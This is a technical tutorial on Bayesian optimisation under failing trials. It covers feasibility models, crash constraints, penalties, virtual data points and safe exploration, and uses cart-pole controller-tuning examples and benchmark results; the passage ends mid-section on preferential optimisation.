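# Avoiding failed trials in Bayesian optimisation: feasibility models, crash constraints and safe exploration

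## Tuning by trial and error when some trials fail

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a system when the only way to judge a setting is to run the system, and each run is slow or expensive. The settings might be the gains of a robot's controller, the composition of a drug formulation or the inputs of a computer simulation. After each run, the method fits a statistical model to all the results and uses it to choose the next setting. This keeps the number of runs small. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) cites a group that found its best antibody formulations with as few as 25 experiments.

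Some settings cause a trial to fail, as when a walking robot falls over, an operator presses the emergency stop, or a simulator aborts with an error code. A failed trial takes time, sometimes damages hardware, and often yields no measurement, only the knowledge that the setting does not work. Standard Bayesian optimisation has no way to use such a result. The best way to handle it depends on how serious the failure is and what information it provides.

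### One gain on a cart-pole

The teaching example in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) is a cart that runs along a track with a pole hinged on top. A motor must push the cart back and forth to keep the pole upright. The controller multiplies four numbers that describe the machine's state by four factors, called gains, and combines the products into a motor command. Three gains are fixed, and the fourth, x, can be set anywhere between −10 and −2.

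A *trial* is one run of the machine with a chosen x. Here it lasts 30 seconds, during which the cart's target position jumps three times. The cost f(x) combines how far the machine strays and how hard the motor works, averaged over the run and weighted as the engineer chooses; lower is better. Stenger and colleagues leave out the equations of motion because the search uses only the gain and the resulting cost.

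Their worked example contains no failures, but later in the article they consider the same machine with an unstable gain. Either someone has to stop the experiment early to protect the hardware, or the cost grows extremely large. This second version is more useful here because some gains in the range let the pole fall. Let g(x) be the quantity we constrain, such as the largest tilt the pole reaches during the trial, and let c be its limit. A trial succeeds when g(x) ≤ c. A trial that breaks this constraint is a *failure*, and a failure that returns no usable measurement is a *crash*.

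### The loop

The search starts with a handful of trials at random or evenly spread gains. Stenger and colleagues recommend about four more than the number of parameters, though three do for their cart-pole. Then the loop begins:

1. Fit a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions, to the gains tried so far and the costs they produced. For every untried gain the model gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation.
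2. Give each untried gain a score that combines the two. The scoring rule is the *acquisition function*.
3. Run a trial at the gain with the highest score.
4. Add the new gain and its cost to the data, and return to step 1 until the allotted number of trials runs out.

The score has to balance gains that look good against gains about which little is known. After the three random trials on the cart-pole, the model predicted a low cost towards the bottom of the range but was very uncertain there, because no trial had tested that region. The next trial was at −10. The two after it stayed close to the best result so far, and by the tenth step the model located the optimum accurately despite substantial measurement noise. Because the lowest measured cost may be partly due to noise, the tutorial recommends choosing the tried gain with the lowest predicted mean cost.

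### How the Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process assigns a joint normal distribution to the values of the unknown function at any finite set of settings. Its *kernel* k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at x and x′ are correlated. In the usual kernels, this correlation weakens as the settings move apart, so using one means assuming that similar gains have similar costs.

Suppose that n trials have produced the list of costs **y**. Let **k**(x) be the list of kernel values between an untried setting x and each tried one, K the n × n table of kernel values among the tried settings, I the identity matrix and τ² the variance of the measurement noise. With a prior mean of zero, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, write the predicted mean and variance at x in this form:

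μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the costs already measured. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and shrinks by an amount that depends on where the past trials lie, but not on their measured costs. In *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, Gramacy and Lee (2010) use this to calculate how much a trial would reduce the uncertainty before anyone runs it. The computing time for a direct solution grows with the cube of n, but stays short for a few dozen trials.

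One common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²). The factor s² sets how widely the function's values vary overall, and ℓ is the *lengthscale*, the distance in parameter space over which the function changes noticeably. A trial at −6 gives little information about −5 if ℓ is short, but makes the prediction precise over much of the range if ℓ is long. Matérn kernels, the other popular family, are similar but allow rougher functions. When there are several parameters, each parameter can have its own lengthscale.

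The noise variance τ² controls how closely the mean follows the data. The mean passes through every measured cost when τ² is zero and smooths them when τ² is positive. Experiments on hardware need a positive value because two runs with the same gain rarely give exactly the same cost.

Practitioners usually choose the values of s, ℓ and τ that make the observed costs most probable, but this can go badly wrong with only a few trials. Stenger and colleagues recommend adding a prior that keeps the lengthscale and the noise within plausible ranges. Far from all trials, μ(x) returns to the prior mean. If costs are scaled to average zero, the predicted cost in an unexplored region is therefore average, with no indication that a trial there might fail.

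### Expected improvement and simple regret

Most of the methods for avoiding failures modify one particular acquisition function. *Expected improvement* is the average amount by which, under the model, a setting beats the best successful trial so far. If η is the cost of that best trial, then

EI(x) = E[max(η − f(x), 0)] = (η − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (η − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. Gramacy and Lee credit this closed form to Jones and colleagues (1998). A low predicted cost raises the score, and so does a large uncertainty.

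In a made-up example, a single trial has a measured cost of −1. The prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The squared exponential kernel gives the following results.

| Distance from the trial | μ | σ | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.91 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 1 lengthscale | −0.55 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 3 lengthscales | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Repeating the trial scores about the same as moving far away from it, and a step of one lengthscale scores nearly twice as much as either. The lengthscale therefore largely determines how far the search moves, and a wrong value makes its steps too short or too long.

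The closed form assumes exact measurements. Stenger and colleagues warn against using it unchanged on noisy ones, but concede that doing so may be fine in practice, given how many hardware studies do it.

The standard measure of success is *simple regret*, the gap between the best result found and the best one possible:

r = f(x̂) − f(x*),

where x̂ is the setting that the search recommends at the end and x* is the best setting that satisfies the constraints. Computing it requires knowing the true optimum, so it appears mainly in tests on artificial functions; on hardware, experimenters fall back on the cost they reached. Simple regret also depends on the final answer alone. A search that dropped the pole twenty times and a search that never dropped it have the same regret if they end at the same gain, so anyone who cares about failures has to count them separately.

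### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Suppose the highest-scoring gain drops the pole and the run returns no cost to enter in **y**. If the engineer leaves the trial out, the model and the scores don't change, and the loop picks the same gain again. The engineer therefore has to include the failure in the search, and the right way to do so depends on which of three problems they have.

*Constrained optimisation* requires only that the final answer be feasible:

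minimise f(x̂) subject to g(x̂) ≤ c, where x̂ is the final answer.

Trials may break the constraint during tuning, and those that do still return both f and g. If c is a limit on how far the cart may overshoot its target, a run that exceeds the limit is still a valid data point. Without constraints of this kind, the task often makes no sense. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a tracking controller tuned for low energy use, where the best choice without a limit on the tracking error is to set every gain to zero. Because g is noisy on a real machine, they require the constraint to hold with at least a chosen probability.

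*Crash constraints* concern what a trial returns:

a trial at x yields f(x) + ε if g(x) ≤ c, and only the label "failure" if g(x) > c.

Here ε is the measurement noise, and the aim is still the lowest cost among the settings that succeed. Failed trials supply no numbers for an ordinary regression model of g to fit, but the success and failure labels can train a GP classifier, which gives a probability of success at each setting. People who optimise computer simulations call this difficulty a *hidden constraint*. *Optimization Subject to Hidden Constraints via Statistical Emulation* (Lee, Gramacy and colleagues, 2010) contrasts it with a policy constraint, where the simulator returns an output that the user then rejects. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) defines a hidden constraint as one that is not explicitly known to the solver. In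 its example, a program that takes the logarithm of x fails for every x ≤ 0, and if nobody has stated that x must be positive, the optimiser can only discover this through failed trials.

*Safe optimisation* extends the requirement to the whole search:

minimise f(x̂) subject to g(xᵢ) ≤ c for every trial i = 1, …, N.

Safe optimisation differs from constrained optimisation mainly in when feasibility must hold, as Stricker and colleagues point out. Safe optimisation methods, of which SafeOpt is the best known, generally need at least one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe, and they guarantee safety only with high probability. An intermediate case allows a *failure budget*, a fixed number of failures after which the search ends. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) includes this budget in its general definition, with safe optimisation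 as the case where the budget is zero.

A single machine can present more than one of these problems. If the pole snaps when it falls, the fall gives no objective value and also must not happen. The wrong formulation can waste time or destroy equipment. On a sturdy cart, a safe method moves slowly outward from its starting gain to prevent falls that would each have lost a minute, while on a fragile one, a constrained method may wreck the equipment before it reaches an answer. Staying well clear of every known failure can also miss the best setting, which may lie right at the edge of what works. Lindberg and Lee designed the search in *Optimization Under Constraints by Applying an Asymmetric Entropy Measure* for that situation.

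### From condensers to walking robots

Designers working with simulations dealt with failed evaluations long before roboticists did. The earliest published hidden constraint known to Le Digabel and Wild comes from a 1967 condenser design problem. The equations were valid only if the flow had a high enough Reynolds number (the ratio that indicates how turbulent a flow is), and the designer could check this only after evaluating the design. Bayesian optimisation developed separately, from work by Kushner in 1964, through Močkus's expected improvement in 1974, to the efficient global optimisation of Jones and colleagues in 1998. That same year, Schonlau and colleagues proposed multiplying expected improvement by the probability that the constraints hold. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) reports that other researchers developed the idea independently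 in 2013 and 2014. Lee and colleagues had meanwhile used a similar product to decide where to place groundwater wells, a problem in which most simulator runs returned a violation and no cost. On hardware, Lizotte and colleagues tuned a robot's gait in 2007, and Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced safe optimisation to control and robotics in 2016. For falls and emergency stops, roboticists mostly used a hand-picked penalty or whatever the robot had recorded before it fell. Marco and colleagues named the problem "learning with crash constraints" and tested their solution on a jumping four-legged robot. They call it the first solution on a real system, although the 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues lists a tracked robot from 2017 under the same heading.

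That review gives the best picture of how widely the method is now in use. It covers 110 studies, published by the end of 2025, in which every trial ran on a physical machine. They were found by searching leading robotics and control venues and adding papers from elsewhere, without a claim to completeness. Locomotion accounts for 28 of the studies, laboratory demonstrators for 26, and robotic manipulation and medical devices for 17 each; the rest include particle accelerators, a combustion engine and a wind farm. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. More than half, 57, used the plain loop with no extension. Sixteen used safe exploration, ten handled unknown constraints, and five dealt with crash constraints, three of which also appear among the ten. In total, 28 studies built constraints or failures into the formulation. The figure of five counts only explicit treatments of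 crashes, and other studies had crashes too. The plain group includes a two-legged walker whose cost came from data recorded before a fall, and at least two studies that gave crashed runs a fixed penalty.

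## Deciding what counts as a failure and how many to allow

Before the first trial, the engineer has to decide which events count as failures and find out what data a failed trial returns. Which method suits the search depends largely on these answers, and on whether the same setting always gives the same outcome, whether a safe setting is available to start from, and how serious one failure would be.

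### Which event ends the trial

The simplest label is the event the engineer wants to avoid, such as the pole hitting the cart. This label is unambiguous, but it can be recorded only after the impact. An automatic limit stops the trial earlier. In *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning*, Marco-Valle (2020) tuned a real cart-pole in 30-second trials, with limits on the machine's state and on the motor command. Any breach marked the controller as unstable and ended the trial. A second controller, which performed poorly but kept the pole up, then took over until the next trial, so the search needed no human help.

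An operator with an emergency stop button can react to dangers that no written limit covers, such as a rattling bearing. But the label then depends on the operator, who may accept a wobble in one trial and stop the same wobble in another. The software also has to handle the interruption. On a two-legged robot, Marco-Valle had to make the optimiser wait after an emergency stop until the robot had restarted.

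If no sensor or person monitors a run, an extremely poor objective value can mark it as a failure, but someone has to choose the threshold.

Some trials end early without being failures. Stenger and colleagues describe searches that stop a run once it is clearly poor, for instance because the machine oscillates, to save time. A gain that causes this is bad but not dangerous, and labelling it a failure would give the feasibility model false information. A trial spoiled by a network error or a mistyped gain gives no information about the intended setting, so it should be rerun. It helps to log the reason for every abort next to the label.

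### Where to put the stop limit on the cart-pole

For a limit on the pole's tilt, physics sets the upper end of the sensible range. If we ignore friction, Marco-Valle's equation of motion gives the pole's angular acceleration as

(g₀ sin ψ − u cos ψ) / r,

where ψ is the tilt, u the acceleration of the cart, g₀ the acceleration due to gravity and r the distance from the hinge to the pole's centre of mass. The cart can push a leaning pole back up only if u is greater than g₀ tan ψ. If the motor manages 5 m/s², that angle is about 27°, and no gain can save a pole that leans further.

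The task determines how low the tilt limit can be. When the target position jumps, the cart has to accelerate towards it, and the pole must lean in that direction to stay balanced. A gain that follows the target quickly therefore needs more tilt than a sluggish one. The made-up numbers below show the effect of three limits.

| Gain | Largest tilt | Cost | Limit 5° | Limit 20° | Limit 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
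| −9 | 4° | 3.1 | success | success | success |
| −6 | 9° | 1.4 | failure | success | success |
| −4 | 14° | 1.9 | failure | success | success |
| −2.5 | pole falls | none | failure | failure | failure, stopped late |

With the 5° limit, the search learns to avoid the two best gains and settles near −9, where the cost is more than twice the minimum. The mistake can't be detected from the labels, because a stopped run at −6 gets the same label as one at −2.5. With the 60° limit, all the labels are correct, but the motor keeps pushing long after the pole can be recovered. At full acceleration the cart gains half a metre per second every tenth of a second, and it may hit the end of the track. The 20° limit separates good gains from bad correctly and stops the run with the bad gain in time.

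Marco and colleagues faced the same choice with their jumping robot, whose motors shut down when they draw too much current. They risked ruling out good controllers if they set the current limit too low and allowing controllers that crash if they set it too high. They estimated the limit from the trials instead of guessing it. The highest jump they found was close to the region of failures, so a cautious limit might have excluded it.

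An engineer who has to guess the tilt limit should choose the loosest one the hardware can stand and record the largest tilt of every run. The engineer can then easily relabel all the runs under a stricter limit, but not under a looser one, because nobody knows what the pole would have done if a stopped run had continued.

### What a failed trial reports

A simulator that aborts may return only an error code. A physical run usually leaves a recording up to the moment it stopped, and a cost can be calculated from that. This can work well for a walking robot. Several studies that Marco and colleagues cite used the distance walked before the fall as the reward, so an early fall automatically scored badly.

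Averages are less reliable. If the pole falls before the first jump in the target position, the run contains none of the hard part of the task, and its average cost can be lower than a good controller's. Marco-Valle also tuned a robot arm that balanced a pole in two-minute trials, and left the first 30 seconds out of the cost to remove the effect of the start. Under that rule, a controller that failed within 30 seconds would leave no data for calculating the cost. Stenger and colleagues warn that designing a cost that stays smooth across the border between failed and successful trials, as a Gaussian process requires, may take considerable expertise.

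The most useful result a trial can report is a measured margin, the value of g(x). If failed trials also return it, ordinary regression on g can predict failures without a classifier. A margin that only successful trials return is still valuable and can justify an extra sensor. In the jumping robot, a rising current shows that the search is approaching the limit, whereas success labels do not change until the first crash.

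A stop limit removes part of the margin. On the cart-pole, every failed run ends at a tilt of about 20°, however bad the gain. The time before the stop is still somewhat informative, since a gain that kept the pole up for 25 seconds is probably closer to working than one that dropped it after one second.

### Detecting failures that still return a number

Some failed trials return a cost but no label marking them as failures. If the engineer knows that no working controller can have a cost above 10, a fixed cut-off is enough to identify these trials. Otherwise the model has to detect which costs are outliers.

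An ordinary Gaussian process does this badly because it assumes normally distributed noise. A measurement far from the curve is then almost impossible, so the fitted curve bends towards it. Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, replace the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails:

p(y | f) ∝ [1 + (y − f)² / (νσ₀²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

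Here y is the measured cost, f the true cost, σ₀ the typical size of the noise, and ν a number that makes the tails heavier as it gets smaller. With ν = 4, a measurement that is 10σ₀ away from the true cost has about 1/3,400 of the probability density of an exact one. Under normal noise the ratio is about 2 × 10⁻²². The heavy-tailed fit can therefore leave a strange point where it is. The full procedure runs as follows:

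1. Run about ten trials without filtering, so that the model has enough data to be useful.
2. Fit the heavy-tailed model to all the trials and flag those that fall in the outer 5% tails of its predictions.
3. Fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the remaining trials and use it to choose the next one.
4. Repeat the check every second trial, including the trials flagged earlier. If it flags more than half of them, ignore the result and use all the data.

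The initial wait matters because a wrongly flagged trial drops out of the ordinary model, and the search is then likely to choose the same setting again.

Martinez-Cantin and colleagues designed this procedure to discard bad data. An engineer who wants to avoid failures has to keep the flagged trials and label them as failures for the feasibility model. Only unexpectedly poor results should count, since an unexpectedly good one may be the best so far.

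Their test on a simulated walking robot shows why flagged trials need checking. In 10% or 20% of the trials, they placed an obstacle in the robot's path that no controller could overcome. The resulting falls scored much like falls caused by bad controllers, and the method flagged some of those too. A flag means only that a trial doesn't fit the model, so it can't distinguish a bad setting from bad luck. The method can also miss failures. Crashes at neighbouring settings have similar results, so the model may fit them as a region of high cost and flag none of them. Stenger and colleagues add that the t-distribution has an extra parameter to estimate and so tends to need more data. With only a dozen trials, looking through the recordings is probably the better check.

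### Whether the same setting always gives the same outcome

A deterministic simulator gives the same result every time, but results on a real cart-pole vary because the starting angle changes a little, the motor warms up, and someone may bump the table. Suppose the largest tilt at some gain is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 17° and a standard deviation of 2°. If the limit is 20°, the probability of success is Φ((20 − 17)/2) ≈ 0.93, so this gain fails about one run in fifteen. With a mean of 11°, the formula gives about three failures in a million runs, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally because it leaves out rare events like the bump.

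The meaning of a required success probability α depends on this variation. If outcomes repeat exactly, each gain either always works or always fails, and one trial shows which. A probability of 0.9 then describes only the model's uncertainty about an untried gain. If outcomes vary, the probability is also a frequency, and α = 0.9 allows a controller that drops the pole once in ten runs for as long as it is in use. That failure rate may be acceptable for a demonstration but too high for a factory.

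Checking a high α by experiment takes many runs. After ten successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5%, at the same confidence level, takes 59 successes in a row.

An easier first step is to repeat one safe setting and see how much the margin varies. Before their search, Marco and colleagues repeated the same jump ten times and measured how much the height and current varied. If the variation is small compared with the distance to the limit, you can trust labels well inside the safe region. Close to the limit, any noisy machine will produce both outcomes, so the feasibility model has to allow for contradictory labels. A single failure among good settings is worth repeating if another failure would do little harm, because a false label also steers the search away from nearby settings.

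### Whether a safe starting point exists

Safe optimisation needs a safe starting setting, even if it performs poorly, and existing manual tuning often provides one. A setting calculated from a model can't be assumed safe until the machine has run it. Marco-Valle calculated a starting controller for the robot arm from a model of a short pole, and it kept that pole balanced. The controller calculated from the same model failed with a pole about twice as long. The search still found a working controller within 20 trials, but only because the arm could stop safely whenever a trial went wrong.

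A safe setting is useful even when failures are acceptable, because the machine can return to it between trials. But a search that only expands outward from one safe setting may never reach a better region beyond a band of unsafe settings.

### What one failure costs

Marco-Valle's examples range from an industrial drill, where breaking a few bits may be acceptable if it leads to faster drilling, to autonomous driving, where a failure can kill people. Most experiments fall between these two, and a rough calculation is enough to show where.

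Suppose that resetting the cart-pole takes one minute, and that each fall has a 2% chance of breaking a part that takes four hours to replace. The average loss per fall is 1 + 0.02 × 240 = 5.8 minutes, mostly because of the rare breakages. Over twenty falls, the chance of at least one breakage is about one in three. An engineer who can accept no more than a 10% chance has to stop after five falls, because 1 − 0.98⁵ is just under 10%. The failure budget is then five, and the acquisition function used to select the next trial can depend on how much of that budget remains.

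If a failure could injure someone, the failure budget is zero. Even certified methods leave some risk, so a physical barrier or an independent hardware stop must back up the search software.

### Choosing an approach

The simplest approach, a penalised cost, records a fixed bad value for every failed trial and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. A feasibility model keeps failures out of the cost data, and a search with a failure budget usually needs one to use that budget well. A certified safe set includes only settings whose predicted margin stays within the limit even after allowing for uncertainty. It needs a margin measured in successful trials, because the search can't tell from success labels alone how close a setting is to failing.

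If no failure is acceptable and there is no safe starting point or no measurable margin, none of these approaches fits. The engineer then has to change the experiment first, for example by adding a tether that catches the pole. In other cases, the table gives a reasonable first choice.

| Approach | Cost of one failure | What the trials must report | If outcomes vary between runs | Safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
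| Penalised cost | A short reset | A failure label | One unlucky run can make a good setting look bad | Not needed |
| Feasibility model | Lost time and some wear, affordable many times | A failure label; a margin helps | The model can estimate how often a setting succeeds | Not needed |
| Failure budget | Damage that is affordable only a few times | A failure label; a margin helps | Keep part of the budget for bad luck | Useful |
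| Certified safe set | Loss of the machine, or injury | A margin from every successful trial | The certificate must allow for the variation | Required |

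## Handling crashes without a separate feasibility model

A crashed trial returns no objective value, and the search can't continue until something replaces the missing value. *Optimization with missing data* (2006) describes this problem in engineering design, where simple optimisers tend to stall and need a person's help whenever the geometry, the mesh or the simulation fails. The simplest remedy is to enter a made-up value for the crashed trial, which requires no second model and no change to the Gaussian process or the acquisition function. How well this works depends on the value entered.

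### Fixed penalties

A penalised cost gives every crash the same bad value. In the made-up cart-pole example from the previous section, the cost was 3.1 at a gain of −9, 1.4 at −6 and 1.9 at −4, and the pole fell at −2.5. With a penalty of 100, the fall is recorded as a cost of 100.

The first problem is that the penalty shrinks the differences between successful trials. Before fitting the model, software usually rescales the costs to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With only the three successes in the data, the costs of the best and worst gains are 2.4 standard deviations apart. Including the penalty reduces that gap to 0.04, which measurement noise can easily hide.

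The second problem is the cliff, where the scaled cost jumps by 2.3 standard deviations between −4 and −2.5. Under a squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 3, the costs at two gains that close together typically differ by about 0.5, so the jump is almost impossible. With a lengthscale of 1, the typical difference is 1.2 and the jump is merely unusual. Fitting the most probable lengthscale therefore gives a short one. Because the lengthscale applies to the whole range, one fall at the edge makes every successful trial less informative, even where the cost is smooth. For example, an exact measurement at −6 reduces the standard deviation at −5 to a third of its prior value with a lengthscale of 3, but only to four fifths with a lengthscale of 1.

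Stenger and Abel (2022), in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*, give a one-dimensional example in which the best setting lies near such a cliff. The model overestimates the cost there, so the acquisition function is low where the search should go.

A small penalty avoids a sharp jump in the cost but can draw the search towards failures. With a penalty of 2, a gain of −2.5, which causes a fall, looks better than a gain of −9, which works. A good penalty is somewhat higher than the costs of successful trials, which are unknown before the search.

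A rule called floor padding gives each crash the worst cost observed so far. *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022) compared it with several fixed constants on artificial functions, with five runs per method. The results with constants depended on the value chosen, while floor padding made early progress as fast as a favourable constant without tuning. Adding a classifier that predicts failures slowed the search on one function and made little difference on another. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, describes the search with the classifier as more conservative.

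The review also reports that a laboratory search with floor padding took 35 growth runs to produce strained films of the magnetic oxide SrRuO₃ with the highest reported transport quality. We can't tell from one successful search how much the padding contributed, but the rule is simple enough that others have adopted it. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026), for example, uses it for failed growths in an automated sputtering system.

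Floor padding still gives every crash the same objective value, wherever it happened. If a crash lies next to the best setting, the model has to fit a step as large as the range of observed values.

### Costs calculated from before the crash

A cost computed from the data recorded before a run was stopped can distinguish controller gains that nearly worked from those that were far from working. The cost must also include a penalty for the missing part of the run, because a plain average of the recorded data can make an early fall look better than it was.

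Suppose a cart-pole run lasts 30 seconds and costs 1.9 per second while the pole is up, and the engineer charges 10 for every second after the stop. The average cost is then

(24 × 1.9 + 6 × 10) / 30 ≈ 3.5

for a fall after 24 seconds, and about 8.9 for a fall after 4 seconds. If worse gains drop the pole sooner, the cost rises gradually, and a Gaussian process can fit it.

This depends on how the machine fails. If the target position first jumps after four seconds, and every gain just beyond the border drops the pole at that moment, the cliff returns, with the cost rising from about 2 to 8.9 between neighbouring gains. To design the cost well, the engineer has to know when the falls will happen, which is often unclear before a first search.

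### Virtual data points

Stenger and Abel choose a different cost for each crash, based on what the model predicts there. The invented result is called a *virtual data point*. It should be bad enough to push the search away, but not so bad that the model has to bend sharply to fit it. Before each new trial, the procedure is as follows:

1. Separate the successful trials from the crashes.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the successes only.
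3. At each crashed setting, use this model to predict the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost.
4. Calculate the pessimistic cost μ + 3σ.
5. If the result is below the best observed cost plus 3σ, raise it to that value. If it is above the worst observed cost, lower it to the worst observed cost.
6. Fit the Gaussian process again, this time to the successes and the virtual points together, and use it to choose the next trial.

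Suppose the model predicts a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at a crashed setting. The pessimistic cost is 4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5, which step 5 lowers to the worst observed cost, 5. The lower limit matters when the model predicts an excellent result at a setting that crashed. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the pessimistic cost is 1.6, close to the best observed cost of 1.4. Step 5 raises it to 2.0, which keeps the search from returning to the same place.

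On the cart-pole, a model with a lengthscale of 3, fitted to the three working gains, predicts a cost of about 2.6 at a gain of −2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The virtual cost is then 3.1, the worst cost observed. This is between two and three standard deviations above the prediction, whereas the penalty of 100 is more than 400 standard deviations above it, so the model can keep a long lengthscale with the virtual cost.

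The procedure recomputes the virtual costs before each trial, so they change as data arrive. If gains close to a crashed one later succeed, the standard deviation there shrinks, and the virtual cost moves towards the predicted mean. This helps when the crash was bad luck, such as a bump against the table, because the false label gradually loses its influence. It is a weakness when the gains themselves caused the crash, because a bad setting surrounded by good ones ends up with a cost only slightly worse than theirs.

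The method also needs successes with different costs. After a single success, the best and worst observed costs are the same, so every crash receives that cost too. The search then moves away from crashed settings only because the model is less uncertain there. Since the model predicts costs and not failures, an engineer can't use it to limit the risk of a crash in the next trial to, say, 10%.

### Tests on ten tuning problems

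The benchmark by Stenger and Abel contains ten simulated controller-tuning problems with two to five parameters. Crashes can occur in seven of them. To estimate how often, they drew ten random lines through the best known setting of each problem and tested 51 evenly spaced settings on every line. The share of tested settings that crashed ranged from 7% to 52% across those seven problems.

Each optimiser had 25 trials per parameter. Stenger and Abel ran each one 50 times on the fast simulations and ten times on the slow ones, with the same initial settings for every optimiser. The table compares two versions of one optimiser, MES-SE-F and MES-SE-V, which differ only in how they treat crashes. Both use the squared exponential kernel and max-value entropy search, an acquisition function that favours trials expected to reveal most about the lowest achievable cost. When a trial crashes, the default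 version uses a fixed value for the balancing robot and the underwater path planner, the cost of the uncontrolled system for the pendulum, and the data from before the crash for the car. For the navigation filter, it keeps an excessive error as measured and uses a fixed value for numerical breakdowns.

The last two columns give the median simple regret, scaled so that 0 is the best cost found in any run and 1 is the median result of random search.

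| Tuning problem | Parameters | Settings that crashed | Runs | Default treatment | Virtual points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing robot | 2 | 45% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | 20% | 50 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Underwater vehicle, path planner | 3 | 52% | 10 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Balancing robot | 4 | 45% | 50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 35% | 50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Underwater vehicle, navigation filter | 4 | 27% | 10 | 1.72 | 1.08 |
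| Self-driving car, path following | 5 | 7% | 10 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Virtual points had the lower regret in six of the seven problems, but differences based on fewer runs are less reliable. The three problems without crashes give an idea of the uncertainty, because the two versions are the same method there and any gap between them should be chance. The regrets were 0.27 and 0.24 on a tank system with 50 runs, and 0.40 and 1.02 on a milling tool with ten runs. The gap for the self-driving car, also from ten runs, is about as large as the one for the milling tool. The car's result reversed when Stenger and Abel used expected improvement instead of max-value entropy search, with a regret of 0.17 for the default and 0.63 for virtual points.

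The clearest evidence therefore comes from the two-parameter robot and pendulum, which had 50 runs each. On the pendulum, the improvement was large with both acquisition functions. The path planner is probably a real exception, because virtual points did worse there in all three comparisons that the benchmark allows, including one with a Matérn kernel. The default version in the table had the best result of all the optimisers on that problem.

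The scaled regrets make the differences in cost look larger than they are. Virtual points lowered the final cost by about 5% for the two-parameter pendulum and about half a percent for the two-parameter robot. In the four-parameter robot problem, almost every optimiser stayed near 0.9 because the best setting lies in an extremely narrow valley surrounded by crashes. Stenger and Abel doubt that anyone would want that setting in practice, since a small disturbance would probably make the robot fall.

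Two alternatives to ordinary Bayesian optimisation did best in the benchmark. With two parameters, the best was pattern search, which tests settings around the best one so far and shortens its steps when none of them is better. Its regret was 0.01 on the robot and 0.00 on the pendulum. A crash does little harm beyond the lost trial, because pattern search only uses the fact that the setting was worse and has no model to distort. With three or more parameters, the best on average was BADS, which combines pattern search with Bayesian optimisation and can fall back on pattern search when the model is poor. Stenger and Abel recommend these two optimisers for simulations with one objective. Both search mainly near the best setting so far, which suits problems with one dominant optimum, like most of the ten in the benchmark.

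Virtual points are more useful when the problem needs an extension of Bayesian optimisation that these optimisers can't easily provide. Because the method changes only the data, it works with any acquisition function. Stenger and colleagues list a study from the same year that combines it with measured constraints, and later studies that combine it with several competing objectives or with operating conditions that change between trials. But the benchmark ranked optimisers by cost alone, so it doesn't show whether virtual points also reduce the number of crashes.

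### Searching near a setting that works

A search that takes small steps from a working controller may cause few crashes. *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) combines such a search with virtual points. The method first runs a small batch of trials, one more than the number of parameters, at the settings that give the most information about the slope of the cost around the current setting. It then takes a step downhill and tests the new setting. If that trial crashes, the search returns to the earlier setting with the lowest predicted cost.

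The virtual cost at a crashed setting x is

max(μ(x), μ(x₀)) + 3σ(x),

where x₀ is the current setting. It is never lower than the predicted cost at x₀, so the virtual point can't make the crash look like a way downhill. This matters when the cost keeps falling right up to the border, as it does when a more aggressive controller performs better until it fails.

Von Rohr and colleagues tested the method on a system of connected water tanks, where a trial crashes if a tank gets too full. They ran each of five simulated problems, with two to eight parameters, ten times from poor starting controllers. With two parameters, random search usually reached a good result sooner, because the local search first had to leave its bad starting region. With more parameters, the local search found much better controllers in the same number of trials. The tests compared the local search only with random search,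 so they don't show whether it beats a global search that also uses virtual points.

On the real tanks, the method tuned two parameters in 33 trials, which took about an hour and a half, and reduced the cost by about 33%. A search with five parameters took 54 trials and reduced the cost by about 50%. Neither search had a crash, so the virtual points were never used, and it was the small steps that prevented crashes. A third search used a stricter limit on the water level, 6.1 litres instead of 7.5. Three of its trials crashed, two during the batches and one after a step, but it reached a result similar to that of the first search.

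A local search needs a working controller to start from, and it can settle in a poor optimum if the objective has several. Its trials can still crash. It mainly suits an engineer who already has a mediocre controller and expects a better one nearby.

### Letting a person compare the trials

Sometimes there is no cost to measure, because the aim is a smooth ride or a good-looking movement. *Preferential* Bayesian optimisation asks a person which of two trials was better and fits a Gaussian process to the answers. If f is the hidden cost and τ the standard deviation of the noise in each judgement, the probability that the person prefers setting A to setting B is

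P(A preferred) = Φ( (f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 τ) ).

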